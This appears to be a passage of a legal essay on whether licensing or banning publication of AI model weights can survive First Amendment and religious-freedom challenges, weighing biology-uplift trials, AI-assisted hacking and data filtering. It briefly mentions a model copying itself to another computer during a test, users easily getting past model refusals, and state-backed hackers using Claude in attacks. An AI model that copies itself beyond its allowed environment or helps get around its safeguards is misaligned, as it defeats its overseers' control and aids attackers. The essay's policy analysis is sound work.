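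Court orders and licensing laws also have different consequences for people who disobey them. In 1963, civil rights protesters marched through Birmingham, Alabama, without a parade permit and against a court order. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their punishment for defying the order, even though the order may have been unconstitutional, because they should have challenged it in court first. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, it overturned a minister's conviction for marching without a permit on the same day, because the permit law gave officials too much discretion. A developer could therefore publish without a licence and challenge the licensing law when prosecuted. Few would try, since a wilful violation of the export laws can bring up to 20 years in prison.

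The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had features of both an injunction and a licensing requirement. It was aimed at one company, as an injunction is, but no judge had examined the evidence.

### What a film censor had to do

The leading case on licensing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. States could still require advance submission, it held, but only under a procedure like this:

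1. The exhibitor submits the film.
2. Within a short period set by law, the censor either grants a licence or goes to court to stop the film.
3. In court, the censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
4. The state may keep the film off the screen in the meantime, but only for the shortest fixed period that lets a court decide properly.
5. The court gives a final decision promptly.

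Maryland's procedure failed every important requirement. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who lost had to sue and persuade the courts that the film was protected. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported appeal, which suggests that the censors were refusing far too much.

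Brennan, who wrote the opinion, worried that exhibitors would not go to court, because a cinema loses little by showing a different film. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would have a strong reason to sue. A university laboratory or a volunteer group probably wouldn't, even though researchers have some of the best free-speech claims.

### Unlimited discretion

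A fast procedure is of little use if officials can refuse for any reason. *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that required newspapers to get the mayor's permission to put vending racks on public pavements. The mayor had to explain a refusal, but the ordinance did not limit the reasons he could give, so he could write that a rack was not in the public interest. A newspaper challenged the ordinance without applying for a permit, and the Supreme Court struck down the mayor's licensing power by four votes to three.

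The Court worried that a newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may stop criticising him, and that if he does punish a critic, a court may be unable to tell because there is no standard to compare his decision with. The majority allowed this kind of challenge only where a licence is closely enough connected to expression, and distinguished ordinary building permits, which newspapers need as much as anyone else. The Ninth Circuit panel applied this test to Bernstein's encryption code. The government would argue that releasing weights is more like putting up a building.

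*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers protected expression. The Fable letter illustrates this concern. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling the company out. There is no proof that they were, but outsiders could not check because the Commerce Department had published neither its reasons nor a standard that applied to other companies.

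### Permits that have nothing to do with content

The government's best precedent for avoiding *Freedman* is *Thomas*. Chicago required a permit for any event in a park with more than 50 people. Organisers of rallies for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and not others, argued that the city should have to go to court whenever it refused one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because football players and picnickers needed permits too, and none of the 13 grounds for refusal depended on what anyone planned to say.

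The Court still required adequate standards and effective review by a court, so Mark and Scher go too far when they write that a content-neutral system needs no procedural safeguards. Chicago's rules met these requirements. Officials had to decide within 28 days and give written reasons, and a rejected applicant could appeal within the agency and then go to court. One ground for refusal was an "unreasonable danger" to health or safety, and a government lawyer could fairly argue that "unacceptable risk" is no vaguer.

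*Thomas* is harder to apply to weights than it looks. A city has to allocate park space because two rallies cannot use the same field at the same time, but any number of developers can publish weights on the same day. A licence for weights would also apply only to publication, while Chicago's permits covered all large group activities in a park.

A more serious problem is that a licensing law needs two standards, one for who must apply and another for who gets a licence. Congress could base the first on computing power, which has nothing to do with content. If officials then refused a licence because the model gave good answers about growing anthrax, they would be judging content, and *Freedman* would probably apply. A refusal would be easier to defend if the reason were that the model had copied itself to another computer during a test.

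### How export licensing compares

An export licence for weights would fall well short of these requirements, and the Fable letter was in some ways worse than an ordinary licence.

| Safeguard | Ordinary export licence | The June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for refusal | Broad judgments about national security and foreign policy | "Unacceptable risk", without naming the feared military use |
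| Short, firm deadline | 90 days, then no limit if the case goes to the president | Licence requirement took effect at once |
| Government must go to court | No, the applicant must sue | No, the company or its customers had to sue |
| Prompt ruling by a judge | Congress excluded ordinary judicial review | No ruling before the controls ended 18 days later |

The limits on judicial review are the hardest to fix, because Congress wrote them into the Export Control Reform Act. A developer who thinks BIS misjudged a model can't bring the usual lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act. Constitutional claims survive, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to exclude them. But like Maryland's film exhibitors, the developer has to start the lawsuit and wait for a ruling, and the model ages in the meantime.

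Secrecy makes this worse because the law keeps licence applications confidential, so a developer who is refused a licence can't easily find out whether BIS approved a similar model. The Harvard Law Review describes the Fable letter as secret and issued without warning. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

The government could reply that is-informed letters are routine. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issues a public rule. That is a good answer for chips, which nobody considers speech, but it would be a poor one if the department used such a letter to stop a developer from publishing weights and a court found the publication protected. The Fable letter restricted access rather than publication, so its connection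 to speech was less clear.

Courts can move quickly when a restraint is urgent. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled on the Pentagon Papers 17 days after the first article appeared, according to Encyclopedia.com's *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Fable's users were without the model for about as long, and no court ruled on their case, although one customer sued after 11 days.

### Would safeguards leave enough time to test a model?

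Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for AI models would probably survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it has clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. This is more lenient than *Freedman*, since an agency could refuse a licence and wait for the developer to sue. A court might accept that if the standards were content-neutral. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices would have excused a city from going to court over licences for sex-related businesses, partly because the owners had enough at stake to sue for themselves.

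In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution, because Congress can't know what the courts will decide, and a system without safeguards could fail the first time a judge ruled that weights are speech. If weights turned out not to be speech, the government would have lost little by setting deadlines and explaining its decisions.

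But good procedures would not solve every constitutional problem. Maryland's censors were looking for obscene films, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It has no such exception for dangerous technical knowledge. If a court found that a model's weights were protected and that the agency objected to the information in the model's output, the agency could follow every step in *Freedman* and still be restricting only protected speech. It would then have to justify the restriction itself, probably under strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher accept that their system might face strict scrutiny, but they are too confident that regular procedures keep it "far from censorship", since Maryland's censorship board also had regular procedures.

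The safeguards also limit how long the government can spend on testing. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Chicago gave its film censors too long, 50 to 57 days, before they had to go to court. The 30 days in the current voluntary process might be short enough, but a trial with real participants to test whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work can easily take longer.

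As a partial solution, Brennan suggested in *Freedman* that distributors be allowed to submit films well before their opening dates. Mark and Scher want regulators to review models at several stages of development, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, so officials could do much of the testing before a developer asked to publish. Officials would have to repeat some tests on the finished model, because late training can change its behavior. Early review would not help much when a small team retrains someone else's open model in a week.

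A missed deadline also matters more for weights than for films. If a film board ran out of time, the state could still prosecute the exhibitor and stop later showings, but a model released because an AI agency missed its deadline and the licence was granted automatically would be public permanently. If silence counted as a refusal instead, the agency could block any model by doing nothing, which *Freedman* forbids.

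The solution is probably to have the agency go to court before its deadline and ask for a short, fixed extension. It would not need to have finished testing, but it would need specific evidence, such as early results showing that the model performs much better than models already available. In Freedman v. Maryland, Justice Brennan declined to set rigid time limits and thought they should suit the film industry, so a judge could reasonably allow longer for model weights, which cannot be recalled once published. The judge would still have to assess difficult technical evidence in a hurry. Justice Harlan, dissenting in the Pentagon Papers case, complained that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish", even though those documents could be read without technical expertise.

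## Could the danger of misuse justify a restriction under strict scrutiny?

The danger of misuse might justify a restriction, but the evidence published so far would probably not be enough. Preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people is clearly a compelling interest. The government would find it much harder to prove that publishing a particular model's weights makes such an attack more likely, and that no milder measure would work as well. A ban on every model above a certain size would almost certainly fail. A ban would have a real chance of being upheld if it covered only models shown in trials to give beginners far more help with a weapon than they could already get elsewhere.

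### The proof that California lacked

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law under strict scrutiny in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Scalia wrote that the state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that it needed to restrict speech to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from conflicting studies. Scalia replied that courts accept such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, which is how the government later won *TikTok*. Under strict scrutiny the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

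The studies were weak. Nearly all found only correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The researcher California mainly relied on had conceded in another lawsuit that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects. California had not restricted cartoons, and Scalia thought this omission alone was enough to defeat the law.

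An epidemic is far worse than a child feeling aggressive for a few minutes, and it seems reasonable to demand less certainty when the harm would be greater. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders after weighing the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". Under that approach, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths would count the same as 100 certain deaths. But few judges would want to revive *Dennis*, which let the government imprison people for what they taught, and the Court adopted a much stricter test for political advocacy in 1969. The formula would also let officials justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. A court would probably give some weight to the severity of the harm, but still require good evidence that the model contributes to the danger.

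The government occasionally wins under strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Florida rule that bars judicial candidates from personally asking for money. Florida had disciplined a candidate for sending out a letter that asked for donations. According to *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, this was only the third time that a law had survived strict scrutiny in a free-speech case. Many lawyers count *Holder* as one of the other two.

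In *Williams-Yulee*, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Florida could not document public confidence in its judges as it could a crime rate. He also wrote that the rule had to be narrowly tailored, not "perfectly tailored". Government lawyers defending a limit on weights would cite both points. But Florida's rule left candidates free to discuss any issue and to raise money through a committee, while a ban on publishing weights would keep people from downloading the model for any purpose. The case is also a weak precedent, since Justice Alito called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag" and many commentators thought the majority had weakened strict scrutiny.

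### What beginners managed with AI's help

Most of the public evidence about mass-casualty risks concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus, three of which formed the core of the process.

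| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

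This trial is much better research than California had in *Brown*, because random assignment lets the researchers attribute a difference to the models. But the government would have difficulty relying on the result, because an estimated 1.4-fold improvement that might be no improvement is ambiguous proof. However, models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence that current ones are harmless. The government could repeat it with a newer model and might find a large, clear difference.

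Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts had attempted, out of eight in total.

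The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge more easily than practical skill. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. It therefore matters a great deal whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or skill. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 essay on policy options for open-weight models, argues that knowledge has been the main obstacle. It gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and motive but failed to make anthrax into a weapon in 1993 because it lacked expertise. But expertise includes practical skill, so the example doesn't show that knowledge was the main obstacle.

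The essay also cites an internal Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues caution that earlier trials of this kind had very few participants, perhaps 8 to 10. A challenger would also point out that a better plan on paper is several steps away from an attack.

### Software flaws and cyberattacks

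The government could show an actual problem more easily in cybersecurity. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Models have since become much better at this kind of work.

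A model that can find software flaws helps attackers, but it also lets software companies find and fix those flaws first, so a ban on publishing it would take a tool away from defenders. In biology, by contrast, few people outside specialised laboratories need help with dangerous viruses. Most computer break-ins cost money or expose private data rather than kill anyone. A court would probably find the government's interest most compelling if the government could show that the model helps people attack hospitals or power grids, and least compelling if it pointed only to a rising number of software flaws.

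### The danger that publication adds

Most of this evidence is about AI in general. The hackers Anthropic caught used a closed model, and the biology studies also relied heavily on closed models. To justify a limit on open weights, the government would have to prove the marginal risk of publishing them.

Publishing a model's weights removes some protections. Anthropic noticed the hackers and closed their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. It is less clear how much these protections help in biology. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards. If a closed model's refusals are that easy to get past, people gain less by downloading an open one.

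The laboratory trial used models without the safety classifiers that companies run to screen requests and answers, so in that respect the models were closer to downloaded copies. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of publishing weights. To do that, a trial would have to compare beginners using the open model with beginners using the closed services that anyone can buy. If the open-model group did no better, a ban on the open model would be hard to defend.

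OpenAI came closer to measuring the added risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. They thought gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), at least one other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

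These results helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights, and another developer could offer similar results in court. The government would answer that the developer had tested its own product and had measured test scores rather than what people could do with the model. But the government carries the burden of proof, so it would need better evidence of its own.

Comparing each model with the last one also has a flaw. If ten developers in turn release models, each slightly more dangerous than the one before, the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. Under *Brown*, all ten developers might win in court, because Scalia wrote that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a fixed level of danger in advance and comparing every model with it.

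The gap between open and closed models also matters. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A delay of that length helps more in cybersecurity, where companies can use the time to repair flaws, than in biology, where a new vaccine or drug usually takes much longer to develop.

The gap also gives the government some warning, because officials who test the leading closed models can learn what open ones will probably be able to do a few months later. NTIA worried in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model, and it recommended that the government track the gap. But three months is very little time. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, and the researchers published the results six months after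 it ended.

### Would a milder measure work as well?

Under *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), once a challenger suggests a plausible alternative to a restriction, the government has to prove that the alternative is inadequate. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see certain sexual material. The Supreme Court kept the law on hold because parents could install filtering software, and the government had not shown that filters would work less well.

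A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In an experiment published in August 2025, researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions removed text related to biological threats from a collection of training data and trained several models on the rest. These models knew much less about the removed subjects than models trained on the unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million words and word fragments about biological threats. This matters for open weights because further training can easily remove ordinary refusals.

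The experiment tested only models with 6.9 billion weights each, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest open models. These models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because a model must be able to recognize insecure software to write secure software.

In court, the experiment would help both sides. A challenger to a flat ban could argue that Congress should have required filtering instead. But if Congress banned only models that failed a test for dangerous abilities, the government could cite the experiment as evidence that developers can comply and still publish a useful model.

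NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group, such as vetted researchers, and widens it as the risks become clearer. This restricts less speech than a permanent ban, and outside experts may find dangers that the developer missed. But NTIA quotes an estimate that such research can take weeks, months or sometimes years, which is long relative to a model's useful life. Staged release also only postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to publish the weights at the last stage or keep them private. Keeping them private has the same effect as a ban.

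Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and who is buying it. This does not stop anyone from publishing, and it can catch an attacker who learned from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But the White House's 2024 screening framework covered only purchases made with federal research money. If the government let other suppliers skip the check while banning the publication of weights, a judge would ask why it had restricted speech first.

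In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The government could argue that the remaining 3% is too many, although a person who orders such a sequence still needs the skill to use it.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast a phone call that somebody else had illegally recorded. The Court said that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. That is a good argument against restricting weights to prevent fraud or harassment, but a poor one against restricting them to prevent a biological attack, because the attacker may expect to die and no punishment can stop an epidemic that has already begun.

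None of these measures would be as thorough as a ban that everyone obeyed, but a court would probably consider their combined effect and how well a ban would work in practice. In *Brown*, the games industry had a voluntary rating system, and about a fifth of people under 17 could still buy games rated for adults. Scalia thought that closing this modest gap could hardly be a compelling interest. A judge would take a much smaller gap seriously if it might let somebody start an epidemic, but the government would still have to explain why screening and filtering were not enough, preferably after trying them.

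### Foreign models and closed models

The argument that an attacker could download a Chinese model instead would be stronger under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny. The essay on open-weight policy says that the best open models are Chinese, and that even Meta recently kept its most capable model closed. If that is right, a ban on American releases would leave a bigger gap than the law in *Brown*, which restricted violent video games but not cartoons, because the models still available would be more useful to an attacker than the banned ones.

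The government could reply that, under *Williams-Yulee*, such a gap is a warning sign but does not automatically invalidate a restriction. It could also extend the ban to Americans who host or use the foreign models, but that would do little to deter someone planning a massacre. Its best answer would still be evidence that the banned model is well ahead of every foreign one in a dangerous ability, though that would justify the ban only until foreign developers caught up.

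Open-weight developers could also object if closed models with the same abilities stayed on sale. In *Brown*, Scalia suspected that a state that singles out one medium may simply dislike it. But the government has a better explanation for sparing closed models than California had for sparing cartoons, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and stop it. The government also hasn't always spared closed models, since the June 2026 order that Khawam discusses applied to two.

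That explanation works only if the companies actually use their control. If a law exempted a closed model that answered almost any request but banned an open model whose developer had thoroughly filtered its training data, a judge could reasonably conclude that the law served more to protect large companies from competition than to prevent attacks.

### The murder manual

The government would not have to meet strict scrutiny if publishing the weights were part of a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of illegal conduct. The case concerned picketers pressing a company to enter an illegal agreement. Lower courts have since applied this rule to people who publish instructions.

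The best-known example began in March 1993, when James Perry murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that the boy had received in a legal settlement. Perry followed a manual for contract killers that he had bought by mail from its publisher, Paladin. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, ruled that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Paladin was responsible.

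Judge Luttig, who wrote the opinion, distinguished between arguing that a crime is justified, which the First Amendment usually protects, and teaching how to commit it. This distinction can apply to software as well as books. He cited *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which the defendants had distributed a computer program that helped people record and analyse illegal bets. The Ninth Circuit had found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with" the crime to keep First Amendment protection.

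Paladin's intent was central to the ruling. For the purposes of its motion to end the case, Paladin had conceded that it meant criminals to use the book to plan murders and that the book had helped Perry. Luttig thought a jury could also infer this intent from how the book described itself, how it encouraged readers to kill, how Paladin advertised it and how little lawful use it had. Without such intent, he wrote, the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse the information. He was particularly concerned about publishers with large, general audiences being held liable.

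A developer who publishes a general-purpose model is in a very different position from Paladin. People had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 100 million times by December 2023, according to figures that CDT quotes, and companies were using them for tasks such as writing software and searching their own documents. Luttig said he was not ruling on instructions for activities that are lawful, or lawful in some circumstances. He thought a lawsuit over such instructions would have only a remote chance of success without real proof of criminal intent.

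The harder case is a developer who publishes a model even though the developer's own tests show that it gives beginners substantial help with a weapon. This developer knows about the danger but does not want an attack. *Rice* left some room to argue that knowledge could be enough, but the Supreme Court has since been cautious about similar claims. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting the Islamic State use their services. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack merely by knowing that terrorists were among their users and failing to remove them. The Court was interpreting a statute rather than the First Amendment, but a developer could make much the same argument.

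Intent also matters under a 1999 federal law against teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The speaker must intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or know that the particular person receiving it plans to use it for one. Someone who retrained an open model to help with weapons and offered it to a group planning an attack would probably break this law, and *Rice* would be a strong precedent against a free-speech defence. Neither the law nor *Rice* would cover the company that published the original model for everyone, unless it shared that purpose.

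## Could a religious claimant win an exemption?

A religious claimant could probably win an exemption to publish a model if the government could not show that the particular model was dangerous, but would probably lose if the government had good evidence that it was. The claimant would not have to prove that weights are speech, because RFRA protects religious practice of any kind. RFRA is also much more useful against a federal rule than the Free Exercise Clause is. But courts have mostly exempted practices that affect few outsiders, while anyone can download published weights.

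### Three possible claimants

Suppose a congregation retrains a powerful model on its scriptures and sermons. The members believe they must offer their teaching freely to everyone. They want to publish the weights so that missionaries can use the model without an internet connection, but a new federal rule forbids publishing them.

Another group might treat an AI model as sacred. In the 2010s Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future to develop and worship a god based on AI. Members of a group like this might believe they have a duty to spread the model itself.

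A third claimant might believe that all knowledge must be shared. The Missionary Church of Kopimism, which Sweden recognised in 2012, teaches that copying information is sacred.

No lawsuit seeking a religious exemption to publish model weights is widely known, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. The cases below concern drugs, beards, foster care and copper mining, so applying them to weights involves some guesswork.

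A model could not bring a religious exemption claim itself. *Regulating Religious Robots* (Ingles 2017) considers a hypothetical law requiring manufacturers to prevent robots from adopting a religion. It concludes that robots have no rights under the Free Exercise Clause or RFRA because they are not legal persons, so their owners or developers would have to bring the claim. The paper is about future robots with their own beliefs and does not discuss weights, but its conclusion would still apply to a group that considers its model divine. The group's members would have to show that the restriction on publishing weights burdens their own religious practice.

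### Is the belief religious?

Courts define religion broadly. The draft law exempted only people who believed in a "Supreme Being", and Daniel Seeger, who refused military service, was sceptical that God existed. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), holding that a sincere belief qualifies if it occupies the same place in a person's life as belief in God does in an orthodox believer's. Five years later, in *Welsh v. United States*, the Court accepted the claim of an objector who had crossed out the word "religious" on his form.

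Those cases interpreted the draft law rather than the First Amendment, and the Court has also limited which beliefs can support an exemption. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), it exempted Amish families from sending their children to school after the eighth grade. But it added that people who rejected modern society as the writer Henry David Thoreau did would not qualify, because his choice was philosophical and personal rather than religious. Many programmers believe information should be free, but most would probably call this a political view.

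The best-known test for unusual beliefs comes from *United States v. Meyers* (1996). David Meyers, whom the government had charged with marijuana offences, said that he had founded the Church of Marijuana and had a religious duty to grow and distribute the drug. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states, approved a list of things to consider:

- whether the beliefs address ultimate questions, such as the purpose of life
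- whether they involve a reality beyond the physical world
- whether they include a moral code
- whether they cover many areas of life rather than one
- whether the group has the usual outward signs of a religion, such as clergy, scriptures, ceremonies and holidays

No single item decides the question. Meyers lost because his beliefs were mainly about marijuana's medical and social benefits.

The congregation would pass this test easily. The group with a sacred model might pass if it had a wider account of the world and how to live in it. A person whose only doctrine is that knowledge must be shared would look much like Meyers, because that belief concerns one subject and people usually defend it by pointing to its practical benefits.

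Isaac Barnes May (2026), a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, takes a more generous view. He thinks beliefs about AI common in AI companies seem to fit the legal definition of religion. His article concerns Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. May argues that this makes Anthropic a kind of corporate conscientious objector, and that RFRA may protect it because the Supreme Court has applied the statute to a for-profit company.

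A company could adapt May's argument, which isn't about publishing weights, to claim that its conscience requires openness, but it would have difficulty. The company in the Supreme Court case belonged to a single religious family, while a large AI company has many investors who are unlikely to share a faith. Amodei also didn't describe his objection as religious. May points out that such a claim could damage a company's reputation by making it look odd or even like a cult, and that Anthropic already had good free-speech arguments.

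### Is it sincere?

Judges may ask whether a claimant really holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true or sensible. In *United States v. Quaintance* (2010), the Tenth Circuit rejected a RFRA defence from a couple who had founded the Church of Cognizance, which taught that marijuana was a god and a sacrament. Border agents had caught members of their group with 172 pounds of it. The court ruled against the couple because the evidence suggested that they were running a business. For example, they had made a courier a member of the church just before he picked up a load.

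A software company that founded a church a week before releasing a model would have the same problem. The government would look for investors, paid services built on the model, and messages between the founders about how to avoid the rule. A congregation that had given away its books and recordings for decades would be much more convincing. In most real cases, the government doesn't seriously dispute sincerity.

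### Smith and its exceptions

The Free Exercise Clause would seldom help any of these claimants against a flat ban. Alfred Smith and Galen Black lost their jobs at an Oregon drug rehabilitation organisation for taking peyote, a cactus containing a hallucinogen, in a Native American Church ceremony. The state refused them unemployment benefits. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against them because Oregon's drug law applied to everybody and did not target religion. Under *Smith*, a law that bans the publication of all weights above some threshold would be constitutional even if it made a religious duty impossible.

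*Smith* does not protect a law that targets religion. When a church that practises Santería, an Afro-Cuban religion, planned to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city banned animal sacrifice but allowed most other killing of animals, including kosher slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rules in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993). A ban on models designed for worship would fail for the same reason, but a rule about biological weapons or computing power would not fail on this ground unless there was evidence that officials had aimed it at believers.

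A law can also lose the protection of *Smith* by treating secular activity better than religious exercise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California allowed people from no more than three households to meet in a home, including for prayer, but let larger groups gather in shops, cinemas and hair salons. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the Court held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a rule treats any comparable secular activity more favourably than religious exercise. Two activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest the rule is meant to protect, whatever people's reasons for doing them.

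The congregation would therefore look for exceptions in the rule. If Congress let universities publish models that churches could not, *Tandon* would probably require strict scrutiny, because publication by either would pose the same risk. An exception for closed models would be easier to defend because a company can monitor a closed model and withdraw it. An exception that let a defence contractor share weights with the Pentagon would also be defensible, since the public would not get them.

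The newest exception comes from *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school district used storybooks with gay and transgender characters and stopped letting parents withdraw their children from those lessons. Because the policy interfered with the parents' right to direct their children's religious upbringing, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny without deciding whether the policy was generally applicable. Parents who wanted a religious model to teach their children could try to rely on this exception. But a ban on publishing weights doesn't put children in lessons that contradict their parents' faith, and the parents could still teach them in other ways. In *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service* (2026), a case about a copper mine, the Ninth Circuit read *Mahmoud* as a decision about education and coercion. Under that reading, *Mahmoud* would give the parents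 little support.

### Is a licensing system generally applicable?

A licensing system is more vulnerable than a flat ban. Philadelphia stopped referring foster children to Catholic Social Services because the agency would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract banned such discrimination, but let an official grant exceptions in her "sole discretion". In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), all nine justices ruled for the agency. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that the contract was not generally applicable because officials could make exceptions, even though they had never made one.

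The Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* traces this reasoning to *Smith*. Justice Scalia explained there that believers' earlier victories came in unemployment benefits cases, where officials decided case by case whether to apply a rule. Critics think *Fulton* took this reasoning too far. The American Constitution Society's *The Radical Uncertainty of Free Exercise Principles* calls the ground for the decision narrow and questionable. *Individualized Exemptions, Vaccine Mandates, and the New Free Exercise Clause* (2022), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, says the change was arguably more drastic than abandoning *Smith*, because *Fulton* turned free exercise into a broad right to equal treatment.

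Export licensing closely resembles the contract in *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*. Officials judge each application against national security and foreign policy interests, considering who will receive the item and for what purpose. A congregation could argue that if officials weigh one applicant's purposes against another's, they must also accommodate religious purposes unless the government can satisfy strict scrutiny.

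The government would reply that every licensing system involves individual decisions, and that *Fulton* cannot be read to let a church drive a truck without a license. This is a good reply if officials judge only the danger of the model, because *Fulton* concerned rules that invite officials to consider a person's reasons for acting. An agency would not be considering anyone's reasons if it measured how much a model helped beginners in a laboratory test and refused every license above a fixed score, but it probably would be if it could waive the score "in the national interest." The clear standards that help a licensing system survive a free-speech challenge would therefore also help it against a religious claim.

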